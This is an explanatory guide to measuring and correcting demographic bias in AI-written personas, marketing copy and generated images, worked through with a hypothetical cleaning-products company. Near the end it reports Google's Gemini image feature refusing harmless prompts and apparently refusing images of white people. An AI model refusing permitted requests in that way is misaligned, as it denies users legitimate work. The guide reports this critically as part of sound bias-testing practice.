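Half of the 200 personas are women and a quarter work part-time, so each attribute could look reasonable separately. If the two were unrelated, 25 women and 25 men would work part-time. The chi-square value is 24, so V is √(24 / 200), or 0.35. The threshold for a large V depends on the number of categories, so the researchers rescaled their scores before comparing different pairs of attributes.

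V can't detect a skew in a single attribute. If all 200 personas were women, gender wouldn't vary, so there would be no relationship to measure. V also can't distinguish bias from a relationship that exists in real life, as it does between gender and working hours. Tidewell should compare the table with official figures for part-time work by gender before deciding that 0.35 is too high.

The study's rankings have the same limitation, but they show that a newer model isn't necessarily less stereotyped. The average rescaled score was 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5, where scores above 1 count as very high. The strongest relationships involved names, which were closely tied to occupation, education and interests.

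Comparing three or more attributes together can reveal differences that don't show up in pairs. In GPT-5's personas, gender and social class were only moderately related. But adding sexual orientation to the comparison showed that GPT-5 and several other models often made bisexual men lower-class, while gay and heterosexual men were more evenly spread across classes.

### Finding the words that mark a group

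Testing how the personas describe people requires examining their wording, because counting attributes can't show this. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compares the words models use for different groups. It treats white people and men as the unmarked groups and looks for words that set other groups apart from them.

The calculation is a weighted log-odds ratio. For each word:

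difference = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

z = difference / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

The word appears a times among the A words written about the group, and b times among the B words written about the comparison group. In a background set of texts, it appears p times among P words. Adding these background counts to the counts for both groups keeps a rare word from looking important because of one or two uses. A z above 1.96 marks the word as distinctive of the group.

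Suppose Tidewell has 50 personas of 70-year-olds and 50 of 35-year-olds, with 5,000 words for each age. "Independent" appears 24 times in the older set and 4 times in the younger one. In 1,000 words of background text, it appears twice. The calculation is:

difference = ln(26 / 5,974) − ln(6 / 5,994) = 1.47

z = 1.47 / √(1/26 + 1/6) = 3.2

"Independent" therefore marks the older customers. If "cardigan" appears three times in the older set and once in the younger one, with the same background count, its z is only 0.7. With so few uses, the difference could easily be chance.

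For a combined group, such as Black women, a word has to pass against both comparison groups, white people and men. A tester who checks 1,000 words should expect about 25 to pass by chance. The tester should also count how many personas contain each word, because a single persona could contain it ten times.

Using "independent" mainly for older people implies that their independence is surprising, even though the word is positive. Cheng and colleagues found many such words in 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. "Strength" and "resilience" marked Black people, "petite" and "delicate" marked Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curves" marked Latina women. None of the main marked words was negative, so a check for negative language would have missed them.

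A ready-made list of stereotypes also proved unreliable. GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from a list of stereotypes about Black people than its Black personas did, partly because "tall" and "athletic" were on the list. The marked-words method doesn't need such a list, but someone still has to judge whether a marked word is a stereotype. For example, "pension" would probably be a marked word for 70-year-olds without being a stereotype.

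### Reading for flattening

A simple first test is to remove names, ages and other direct references to identity from the personas, then ask a colleague to guess each person's group. If the guesses are nearly always right, the descriptions probably depend too much on group membership. In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, a program correctly identified the group for 96% of GPT-4's personas.

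Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, measured flattening in self-descriptions that five open models wrote as people from 15 demographic groups. They counted the marked words in the texts. To measure variety, they used software to represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between the texts for each group. Descriptions of non-binary people were generally the most alike and had the most marked words, while those of men were among the most varied. Texts about Middle Eastern and Hispanic people tended to be more alike than those about other ethnic groups.

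Stereotyping decreased when the prompt implied an identity with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", instead of stating it. Presenting the details as an interview, with a question about gender and then an answer, also helped. Both methods also brought survey answers closer to those of real people in the group, which suggests that a surname doesn't work only because the model partly ignores it. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse than the much smaller OLMo 2 7B.

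Lutz and colleagues compared invented groups with each other, so the distances they measured can't show how varied real people's descriptions would be. The 2024 paper *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which drew on 3,200 human participants and covered 16 identities, found that four models misrepresented groups and understated the variety within them. A company could usefully compare its AI-written personas with a few dozen customers' own descriptions of how they clean their kitchens.

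Some flattening is obvious only to people who know the group well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, asked ten carers and professionals to create and question personas of people with Down syndrome. The system drew on published accounts of real lives, and participants thought many of its facts were right, including the use of checklists and visual schedules. But one participant called the persona "one note". It was relentlessly cheerful, and participants found its speech far too polished. Its replies followed a pattern of an answer, a reason and then a question back.

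The menu for creating a persona also stopped at age 40, because the source data covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants thought this reflected an outdated assumption about how long people with Down syndrome live. Any persona template is worth checking for such limits, since a tester who looks only at the output might wrongly attribute them to the model.

### What reweighting can repair

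The result of the fourth step depends on the reference population, even when a persona collection is carefully made. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tested a public set of a million Korean personas from NVIDIA. A statistical model based on official data set the demographic attributes, and a language model wrote the descriptions. Song and Hong used total variation distance to compare the mix of sexes, age groups and provinces with official figures.

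The distance from the population register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points, so no group defined by those three attributes could be over- or under-represented by more than that. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points. Among the personas, 15.2% were aged 70 or over, compared with 16.3% in the register and 15.2% in the census. The personas may match an earlier population, since the register had changed by 1.6 points in the previous 15 months. A tester who used only the register might miss this possibility and conclude that the model underrepresents old people.

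Both distances are small, and in a set of 200 personas chance would matter far more. The difference between them shows why a report should also specify who is included in its reference figures, including whether foreign residents are.

If a set of personas has the wrong mix, a team can correct for it by giving some answers more weight than others. *Cell weighting* divides the personas into detailed groups, such as women in their thirties in Seoul. Each persona's weight is its group's official share divided by the group's share of the personas. *Raking* needs only the official totals for each attribute. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then age, then province, and repeats until all three match. In the Korean data, raking cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Cell weighting cut it to zero, as it always does when every group contains at least one persona.

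Suppose 20 of Tidewell's 200 personas are 60 or over, but the target is 30%. Each older persona gets a weight of 3 (30% / 10%) and each younger one a weight of about 0.78 (70% / 90%). This corrects the age mix, but the set now provides about as much information as 138 equally weighted personas.

Weighting can't improve the older personas. If all 20 are retired grandparents in dated kitchens, weighting only counts each of them three times. It also can't create a missing group. When Song and Hong divided the million personas by single year of age, 25 of the 2,754 groups were empty. Weighting by sex, age and province doesn't correct education, occupation, the written descriptions or any unrealistic answers. It doesn't help with a planning sketch such as Sarah either, because a designer can't use a weight of 0.78 to design a bottle.

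### Building better personas

A team can avoid much of this reweighting by choosing the demographics before the model writes anything. It might draw a record from census data for a 67-year-old woman who rents a flat in Sheffield and lives alone, then ask the model to describe her. A company with good customer records can draw from those instead. Sampling this way fixes the mix of every attribute in the records, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model should add as little to each record as the task allows.

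The record has to preserve how attributes occur together. When Doan and colleagues let models choose jobs for people in each country, many Swiss personas became watchmakers or software engineers. The researchers then drew occupations independently of region. This removed the stereotype but gave every country roughly the same mix of jobs, which isn't realistic either. Data that links occupation and region would avoid both problems but often isn't available.

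Customer research can supply details that a census can't, such as what annoys people about a spray bottle. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026), a research prototype from Adobe, bases a persona's answers on real customer comments. For each question, the system retrieves relevant comments, limits the reply to what they support and gives no answer if it finds too little evidence. A summary links each claim to its source. Truss also proposes a card for each persona that lists where its data came from, how many customers it represents and which topics it doesn't cover.

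Fourteen experts in design, product management and related fields valued the persona's sources and refusals, but the study didn't test whether its answers were correct. Accurate quotations can also come from an unrepresentative group. If the comments come mainly from social media, the persona may be a poor guide to customers who never post there.

People from the group can catch errors that census records and customer quotations would not reveal. Wu and colleagues compared their participants' judgements with those of an automatic stereotype detector, which scored 99% on a combined measure of accuracy for Down syndrome stereotypes. But GPT-4 had generated most of the detector's examples by expanding 30 hand-written sentences into 500 more, so the test sentences may have closely resembled the training ones. The detector also labelled each sentence separately, which makes it poorly suited to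 detecting patterns across answers, such as every answer being cheerful.

The study's reviewers were carers and professionals, not people with Down syndrome. Some doubted that the people they knew could work as waiters or speak up for themselves. It is hard to tell whether such doubts correct an unrealistic persona or add a new stereotype. A company checking a persona of an older or disabled customer should ask several people from that group to review it, and pay them for their time.

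Interviews with a few varied customers are the best starting point for a planning sketch, and the model can help summarise them. A simulated survey needs to start from census or customer records, because a handful of interviews can't establish the right mix of people.

### When synthetic personas are worth using

The main argument for synthetic personas is that they are quick and cheap enough to use when a team would otherwise do no research. A team can try a questionnaire on them and find confusing questions before paying real people to answer it. Several experts in Truss's study wanted to use them to test reactions to early ideas, when recruiting customers would take too long. Personas can also suggest objections that nobody on the team had considered, which can be useful even if the model is wrong about how common they are.

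Supporters also hope to reach people who are hard to recruit. This argument is weaker, because the models in the study by Lutz and colleagues produced the most stereotyped descriptions for some of the groups researchers may find hardest to reach. A team that can't find ten Middle Eastern customers to interview would also have trouble noticing that its Middle Eastern personas are wrong.

There is some evidence that personas can predict preferences, but not enough to justify using them in place of a test with real customers. Yu and colleagues asked a model to choose captions for 49 *New Yorker* cartoons. When the personas had life stories, the model's majority choice matched the public's favourite 59% of the time (interval 45% to 72%), compared with 51% when they had short demographic descriptions. A team choosing between two advertising slogans would want higher accuracy, and Yu and colleagues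 state that their system does not replace studies with people.

Before relying on a simulated survey, a company can ask the personas questions that its customers have already answered. If 35% of customers in Tidewell's last survey had bought a refill but 70% of the personas say they have, Tidewell shouldn't trust the personas' answers about a new refillable bottle. It should use several such questions and keep the real answers out of the prompts. Even a close match would be only moderate evidence that the personas' answers are accurate for a product nobody has bought yet.

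## Testing marketing copy

In copy, a default usually appears as an *assumed reader*, the person whom every sentence fits. "Wipe down the worktops before the school run" implies that the reader is a parent, "Protect the kitchen you've invested in" a homeowner, and "when you get in from the office" someone who works away from home. "Just squeeze and see the shine" implies strong hands and good eyesight. Dates can also exclude people. A July offer for "summer barbecues" arrives in winter in Sydney, and "the holiday season" often means only Christmas. A keyword check would miss all of these lines because none contains an offensive word or names a group.

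When the brief names an audience, the model may choose different selling points for different groups. This is a second kind of default, and it needs a separate test from the first.

### What studies of generated copy have found

The most detailed evidence comes from eBay, where sellers can have a language model write an item's description. Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, narrowed 10,000 of these descriptions down to 120 that looked potentially biased, and four experts commented on them. Most of the problems the experts found concerned gender, and the researchers sorted them into six kinds. They then measured the problems in text from GPT-3.5 and from eBay's own model, using 50,000 descriptions from each:

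| Problem | Example | GPT-3.5 | eBay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming a body size | A size 4 dress is a "great fit for most" | 10.1% of clothing | 14.3% of clothing |
| Shutting out other buyers | Pyjama trousers "designed exclusively for men" | 8.6% of clothing, shoes and accessories | 11.4% of the same |
| Guessing who will buy | A baby bottle for "moms" | Under 0.1% of all items | Under 0.1% of all items |
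| Praising different features | Jeans are "toughest" for boys, "flattering" for girls | Found in paired tests | Found in paired tests |
| Suggesting different activities | Sunglasses for hiking (men) or errands (women) | Found in paired tests | Found in paired tests |
| Selling less actively | "Order today" and similar phrases | 27.0% of men's items, 21.5% of women's | 24.2% of men's items, 21.3% of women's |

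The low figure for guessing the buyer may be too low, because the researchers searched for words such as "mom" and "boys". That method misses copy that only implies who the reader is.

The paired tests used 50 products. Each pair differed only in the gender given in the product data, and 500 descriptions were generated per pair. Even with the gendered words hidden, a simple program identified the intended gender more than 90% of the time. That figure would probably be lower for a random selection of products, because these came from descriptions the experts had highlighted. The figures for "order today" compare men's products with women's products, not the same product with the gender changed, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the products.

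Human copywriters use stereotypes too. *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products* (Pessach and Poblete, 2024) found them in existing online listings, although many of the products were explicitly gender-neutral. A company that wants to know whether a model has made its copy worse should run the same tests on its older copy.

Models also address some readers more firmly than others. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages about energy and climate, aimed at men or women of four age groups in five US regions. In all three models, messages for men used more words like "will" and "must", relative to words like "might" and "could", than messages for women did. But messages for women contained slightly more direct commands, so which group gets the more forceful copy depends on what the tester counts. The study did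 not measure whether the messages persuaded anyone.

Its word lists also show how easily chance differences can look like a pattern. "Midwest" and "southeast" were among the ten adjectives most typical of Llama's messages for men, although the prompts named every region equally often for both genders.

Researchers had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for financial services, aimed at 17 groups defined by gender, age, income, education or marital status, and here too the themes varied with the group. They compared each group's slogans with ones written for any individual, which is a useful baseline for other tests.

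### The first test: which reader the copy assumes

Tidewell could ask a model 100 times for a 60-word description of a refillable kitchen spray, each time in a new conversation and without mentioning the customer. Two people would then record every line that makes an assumption about the reader. A line counts if it would be false or odd for someone who might otherwise buy the spray. "Whether you're cooking for one or clearing up after the kids" mentions parents but doesn't assume the reader is one, so it doesn't count.

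The brief should not hint at a reader, which is harder in some languages. *Beyond Names* tested requests for educational advice in Italian, where the ending of a noun or adjective can reveal the speaker's gender. Changing only those endings shifted the recommendations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A team working in such a language can run the brief in both masculine and feminine forms and compare the results.

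Suppose Tidewell's coders find these assumptions, and its customer research shows how many intended customers each one doesn't fit (all figures invented):

| Assumption | Descriptions | Customers it doesn't fit | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at home | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Job away from home | 23% | 45% | 10% |
| Good grip and eyesight | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| Owns the home | 12% | 35% | 4% |

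The last column multiplies the two before it to give the chance that a randomly chosen customer, reading a randomly chosen description, meets a line that doesn't fit them. By that measure, the assumption about children is the biggest problem. But a customer with arthritis has a 58% chance of meeting a line that assumes a good grip, and may conclude that they can't use the bottle. The tester should report both the overall chance and the chance for the people affected.

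Once people have found the recurring phrases, software can search for them in later copy. Kelly and colleagues built their list of body-size phrases this way, checked 50 matches for each phrase and found no false alarms. That check can't reveal phrases missing from the list, so people still need to read a fresh sample from time to time.

### The second test: changing only the audience

The audience-swap test compares copy for two groups from briefs that are otherwise identical. Testers can easily change something besides the audience by accident, such as the brief's writing style, which can also affect the output. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF, 2026) asked GPT-5 for gift recommendations, wording the requests in more "masculine" or "feminine" styles without stating the recipient's gender. The more feminine requests produced more words like "cozy" and "luxury", and the more masculine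 ones produced "durable". In one condition, responses to feminine requests were also less likely to include prices.

But GPT-5 also wrote most of the requests, and ARF's published samples differ in more than style. One feminine request was for a "chic, cozy, and thoughtful" list, so the model may have just repeated a word from the request. Some samples include a request for prices and others don't, which makes the price result hard to interpret. The study is still a good reason to keep the tone of a brief fixed.

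For Tidewell, the test would run like this:

1. Write one brief containing the product facts, the price and any current offer.
2. Make two versions that differ in one phrase, "for customers in their thirties" and "for customers in their seventies".
3. Add a version with no audience, and one that describes the same audience in other words, such as "for customers aged 70 to 79".
4. Generate 100 texts from each version, each in a new conversation.
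5. Hide any mention of age and mix the texts together before the coders see them.
6. Record the topics, adjectives, reading level, price cues and calls to action in each text.

The rewording in step 3 shows how much the copy changes when the audience stays the same. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this control at Microsoft in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*. They compared "jobs for female" with "jobs for male", and also with "jobs for women", a rewording that should make no difference.

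For adjectives, the tester can use the marked-words method described for personas. A common measure of reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year a reader would need to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A 60-word text with 84 syllables scores 5.6 if it has five sentences and 8.7 if it has three. Because two full stops can change the score this much, it is only useful as an average over many texts.

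Tidewell's 100 texts per version might give these invented results:

| | Thirties | Seventies | Seventies, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the easy-squeeze trigger | 18 | 71 | 66 |
| Mentions the refill discount | 52 | 22 | 25 |
| Uses "gentle" or "trusted" | 22 | 63 | 45 |
| Tells the reader to order | 58 | 37 | 40 |
| Average reading grade | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The discount appears 30 points less often for older customers, and rewording the audience description changes that very little. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since its 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43 points. The result for "gentle" and "trusted" is less certain. Rewording the audience description cuts the figure from 63 to 45, so much of the gap depends on how the brief describes older people. Tidewell could use the version with no audience, not shown here, to see which age group its ordinary copy most resembles.

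### Tailoring or stereotype

A difference between versions isn't automatically a fault, since a customer with weak hands does need to know about the trigger. Fox and Schuster (2026) describe bias as a systematic distortion "not based on objectively justified differences", which leaves the marketer to decide what counts as a justification. Four questions help:

- **Does evidence about these customers support the difference?** Complaints, sales records and interviews count. A general belief that older people prefer "gentle" products doesn't.
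- **Does either group lose useful information or a better offer?** If so, the difference is hard to defend even when the evidence about average preferences is good.
- **Would the other group want the same thing?** Some people in their thirties have sore hands, so the trigger probably belongs in both versions.
- **Does naming the group have the same effect as stating the stereotype?** If it does, the model may be treating every member of the group as an example of it.

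Leaving out the discount fails the second question because, even if Tidewell's older customers care less about price on average, those who do care would miss an offer they could have used. The simpler wording is harder to judge, since it might help some readers and patronise others. But if the text contains the same facts, a lower reading grade is harmless, and both groups could get the simpler version.

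Tidewell could test the fourth question with a method from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), which examined the advice that models give to autistic people. The researchers first checked how a stated stereotype changed a model's choices, then whether mentioning autism changed them in the same way. Tidewell could request copy for "customers who find new products confusing" and compare it with copy for customers in their seventies. If both leave out how the refill works, the model is probably treating age as a sign of confusion.

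Evidence about a group's average is a limited justification for copy, because copy can suit a group on average and still misjudge most of the people in it. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), giving models a person's demographic details brought the answers of five out of seven closer to the group's average. The improvement came from making the answers within each group more alike, not from predicting individuals better.

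Tailoring ads by age or gender may also bring little commercial benefit. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three models to generate 780 ads for newspaper articles and ran a selection on Meta's platforms in the UK. They tailored the ads to men, women, young adults or people over 55 by changing the style, adding themes or emphasising different parts of the article. Overall, none of the three methods significantly increased engagement, such as likes and comments, compared with untailored ads.

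Writing ads in a style meant for a particular age group backfired with older adults. Of those who saw an ad in the style meant for them, 14% engaged with it, compared with 19% for the ad written for everyone. When the researchers let Meta choose the audience, 14% of the people shown a picture with no text were over 55. Adding text in the "older" style cut that share to 8%. Besides leaving out a selling point, copy tailored to a group can therefore reduce how many of its members see the ad.

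These results come from ads for a single article. Meta's software also controls who sees each version, so the engagement figures don't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, the results suggest that a team should justify tailoring rather than assume it helps.

Asking customers is useful, but their answers depend on the question. In a survey for the same study, older adults personally preferred an ad with added themes, but when asked what people like them would prefer, they most often chose the "older" style that had done worst in the live test. Tidewell should also show older customers the version for younger people, and ask which version they would want to read themselves.

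### Using a language model as a judge

Reading 400 texts for a dozen features takes time, so many teams will want a language model to do it. An *LLM judge* is a model that scores or labels another model's output against written criteria. It works best when given one narrow question per text, such as "Does this text assume that the reader has children?", and told to quote the words that support its answer so that a person can check it quickly.

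*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists several faults of LLM judges from earlier research: the order of two texts can affect which one a judge prefers, judges favour text they generated themselves, and a judge can give very consistent answers that people don't agree with. Judges' preference for their own text may have affected the ads on Meta, because El Fraihi and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the best ads and GPT-4o had written a third of them. It is safer to use a judge from a different developer.

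A judge may also assess style more reliably than substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked legal exam papers written by other models. Its marks for style and language were close to the human examiners', but it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. Ad copy is much simpler than a legal argument, but a judge could still approve a friendly text that leaves out the discount. Checking each text against a list of the facts it should contain guards against this.

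The judge may have the same bias it is supposed to detect. Wang and colleagues found that changing only the demographic words in a search could change GPT-4o's rating of an ad's relevance, in line with stereotypes about gender and occupation. Tidewell can test for this by changing only the stated age in 50 finished texts and running the judge again. If the judge flags a line as "patronising" for a 70-year-old but not for a 30-year-old, someone has to decide whether the difference reflects good judgement or a stereotype.

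People can be poor judges too. The 20 annotators in the eBay study flagged 7,527 of the 10,000 descriptions, partly because they misunderstood the instructions and counted lines like "great for any baseball fan" as exclusionary. All 20 described themselves as white, which may have affected what they missed.

The judge's agreement with people therefore needs to appear next to people's agreement with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives both figures for a judge that compared research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The second figure shows that the task was hard for everyone. Without it, 68% would look poor. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so the interval around the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%.

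Tidewell's check needs to include texts that the judge passed as well as texts that it flagged, because checking only flagged texts can find false alarms but not missed problems. Kelly and colleagues used GPT-4o to flag 120 of their 7,527 descriptions, then read 200 of the 7,407 it had passed and found no missed problems. That result is still compatible with problems in up to about 1.5% of the passed descriptions (3 divided by the sample size is a good approximation). That would be about 110 descriptions, nearly as many as GPT-4o flagged.

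## Correcting a skewed result without creating a new one

Tidewell's pictures included too few older customers and showed more than half of those in dated rooms. A remedy needs to fix both problems, but many fix the first while leaving the second unchanged or making it worse. The options range in effort from adding a few words to a prompt to organizing a photo shoot.

### Stating attributes in the prompt

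If the prompt asks for "a 70-year-old woman", the generator no longer has to fill in her age or gender. This usually works for a single picture, but the attributes left unstated can become more skewed. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested eight generators on 1,024 prompts, with ten images for each. Adding one attribute to a plain occupation, as in "an Asian botanist", increased the average skew in the other attributes. "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Stating age, gender and skin tone together is therefore safer.

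Naming a nationality in an image prompt can change what people wear. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion drew American, British and Australian people in aprons for cooking and polo shirts for golf, but drew people from countries in the Global South in very similar clothes whatever they were doing. A prompt for "a Sudanese customer cooking dinner" probably needs to specify ordinary clothes.

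Words such as "diverse" leave the choice of people to the model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* added diversity instructions to prompts for five occupations in five generators. The results include these:

| Generator and job | Women, before and after | White people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, CEO | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% → 90% | 100% → 10% |
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 70% → 100% | 10% → 40% |
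| FLUX.1-dev, CEO | 56% → 33% | 100% → 60% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

Each figure comes from at most ten images, so none is precise. But a jump from no women to only women is too large to be due to chance, and it replaces one uniform set of CEOs with another.

Dove, the beauty brand, publishes a *Real Beauty Prompt Playbook* with a glossary for more inclusive and realistic images. The Unstereotype Alliance recommends the playbook's approach, which is to describe features of real people in the prompt. This should work better than asking for "diverse" people because it leaves less for the model to choose, but there seems to be no independent test of the guide. Some models may also fail to produce ordinary-looking people when asked. When software optimised images for a reward model's score, even a request for "an unattractive face" produced an attractive one.

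### Drawing attributes from a target

For a batch of pictures, someone can decide in advance how many each group should get. Nizam and Davis call this target-based prompting, and their 2026 experiment is the most detailed test of it. Once the user has declared a target, their system takes three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiment) lists the groups and writes a version of the prompt for each, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
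2. The system multiplies each group's target share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. If the total is off, it adjusts some groups by one.
3. The generator makes that number of pictures from each version, and software measures the skin tones.

Nizam and Davis made 200 headshots for each of 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they made 50 with the plain prompt and 50 for each of three targets. They also made 50 plain and 50 balanced pictures for each of six other prompts, such as "a smiling person", which brought the total to 6,600.

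When the target was equal shares of six skin types, the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30% of people in high-status jobs, and from 18% to 33% in middling ones. In low-status jobs, the generator had overrepresented the darkest type, and its share fell from 34% to 18%. For "a smiling person", the two lightest types had made up over 80% of the pictures, and after balancing, the six types had nearly equal shares.

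The researchers also compared their system with three earlier methods. EntiGen makes fixed changes to the prompt, ITI-GEN learns from reference photographs, and Fair Diffusion steers the picture while the generator removes noise. The table gives the alignment error against equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.67 means that everyone is in one band:

| Method | High-status jobs | Middling | Low-status | Average |
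|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN did worse than no correction. With EntiGen, between 77% and 93% of the people had dark skin, depending on the job's status. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so "dark skin" in a prompt has a strong effect and "light skin" has little. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it fits the evidence on marked captions. It would also explain why target-based prompting worked least well for low-status jobs, where the system had to make people lighter.

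The method also worked with equal shares on SDXL Turbo (the average error fell from 0.147 to 0.013), Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.039 to 0.012) and DALL·E 2 (0.029 to 0.007). Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For DALL·E 2, it reports an 80% improvement in high-status jobs, but its error figures give 55%. For Realistic Vision's plain high-status pictures, it reports an error of 0.179, but the skin-tone shares give at least 0.22. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result.

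The second target was halfway between equal shares and the language model's statistics. With that target, 48% of the people generated in high-status jobs had light skin, 26% medium and 26% dark, so the method can adjust the mix by degrees.

The third was a stress test with a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian people. Of the 50 high-status pictures, 43 showed the darkest skin type and none showed the two next-darkest types. Only 40 of the 50 should have come from the prompt for Black people, so at least three people from other groups had the darkest skin. The system could meet a racial target and still give almost everyone the same skin type.

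The experiment is good evidence that fixed numbers work better than vague wording for skin tone in headshots from older models. It provides little evidence about whole scenes or stereotyped portrayal, which Nizam and Davis didn't check. For gender, they showed the method working only in sample pictures.

### Allocating 40 pictures

Suppose Tidewell wants 40 pictures for a new campaign. Its intended customers are 55% women and 30% people aged 60 or over, and it has set a skin-tone target of 60% light, 20% medium and 20% dark. That gives 22 women, 12 people aged 60 or over, and 24 people with light skin, 8 with medium and 8 with dark.

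These totals alone wouldn't prevent all 12 older people from sitting down while younger ones clean. Tidewell therefore chooses four activities, gives each ten pictures, and divides every group among them. Each letter in this table is one picture, showing a person with light (L), medium (M) or dark (D) skin:

| Activity | Women under 60 | Men under 60 | Women 60 or over | Men 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
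| Using the spray | L L L M | L M D | L D | L |
| Cooking | L L M D | L L M | L | L D |
| Serving guests | L L L D | L L M | L D | M |
| Relaxing | L M D | L L L D | L M | L |

Every activity has ten people, including three older people and five or six women, split six, two and two across the skin-tone bands. No group defined by age, gender or skin tone is tied to one activity, and the older people don't all have light skin. Some combinations, such as older men with medium skin, still have only one picture, so they can appear in only one activity.

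Each letter becomes a prompt with the same structure, such as "a 67-year-old woman with dark skin wiping a worktop in a modern kitchen, photograph". The description of the room needs to be the same for everyone. Tidewell could also give a hearing aid to one person in each of the four activities, choosing people who differ in age and gender.

If a picture is unusable, the team should run the same prompt again. Replacing it with a picture from an easier prompt would gradually remove the people the generator draws badly. Rounding can also exclude small groups. In a campaign of 40 pictures, a group with a 1% target gets 0.4 of a picture, which rounds to zero. Planning ten campaigns of this size together would give the group four pictures.

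### Supplying reference images

Many generators accept pictures alongside the prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* gives a limit of 14 images per prompt. A reference photograph can show details that are hard to describe, such as how someone holds a braille display or what an ordinary kitchen in Lagos looks like.

There is little direct evidence that uploading pictures reduces a skew. ITI-GEN's poor result is a warning, but ITI-GEN learns from a whole set of photographs in a separate training step, not from a few attached to a prompt. Uploaded pictures also have their own defaults, so a team that uploads stock photographs of attractive people in their thirties will probably get more of them. Reusing one photograph could make a whole batch look alike. The new picture may also resemble a real person too closely, so the team needs that person's permission. *Gemini 3.1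 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the model, lists occasional copying from the user's picture as a known fault when editing images.

### Rewriting prompts automatically

A language model that rewrites prompts can introduce a skew, but a developer can also use it to reduce one. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* presents a method called FairPro, which prompts the language model inside the generator to identify the stereotypes a prompt is likely to produce. The model then writes new instructions for interpreting that prompt, which keep any attribute the user stated and vary the others. For example, "a male art teacher" stays male, but his age and ethnicity can change.

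FairPro reduced the skew in the models tested. Prompt-following scores hardly changed (0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image), and generation took 5% more computation for Qwen-Image and 23% more for SANA 1.5. A team can use FairPro only with access to the generator's built-in instructions, which most commercial products don't provide.

The Brandtech Group, a marketing company, sells a tool called Bias Breaker. According to Creativebrief, it adds details of age, race, ability, gender identity or religion to a simple prompt, and varies them each time. Brandtech built it to correct skews like the one it found in pictures of "a CEO" made without the tool. Two of five image models drew only men in 100 pictures, and the other three drew 85% to 98% men. No independent test of Bias Breaker seems to exist, so a buyer should ask for the same counts from pictures made with it.

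Random additions are also less reliable than a fixed plan. If a tool gave each of Tidewell's 40 customers a 30% chance of being older, it would usually produce between 6 and 18 older people instead of the planned 12. A tool that adds religion may also give every Muslim woman a headscarf.

The best-known failure of automatic diversity came from Google in February 2024. Its Gemini app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024) and appeared to refuse requests for images of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature.

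Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation of what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for open requests, such as someone walking a dog, but hadn't allowed for requests "that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't explain whether the tuning changed the image model or the prompts it received.

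Other generators made similar errors when users asked for diversity. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) added diversity instructions to historical prompts for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion. In its tests on race, diversity rose in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. These models are old, but a brand with a heritage campaign should still turn off any automatic diversity tool and research who was there at the time.

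### Changing the model or version

Switching generators takes little effort if the team already pays for several, but the team then has to repeat the whole test. Switching may also replace one skew with another. A team that left GPT Image 1.5 because it drew too many men could switch to Nano Banana, which drew 94% women.

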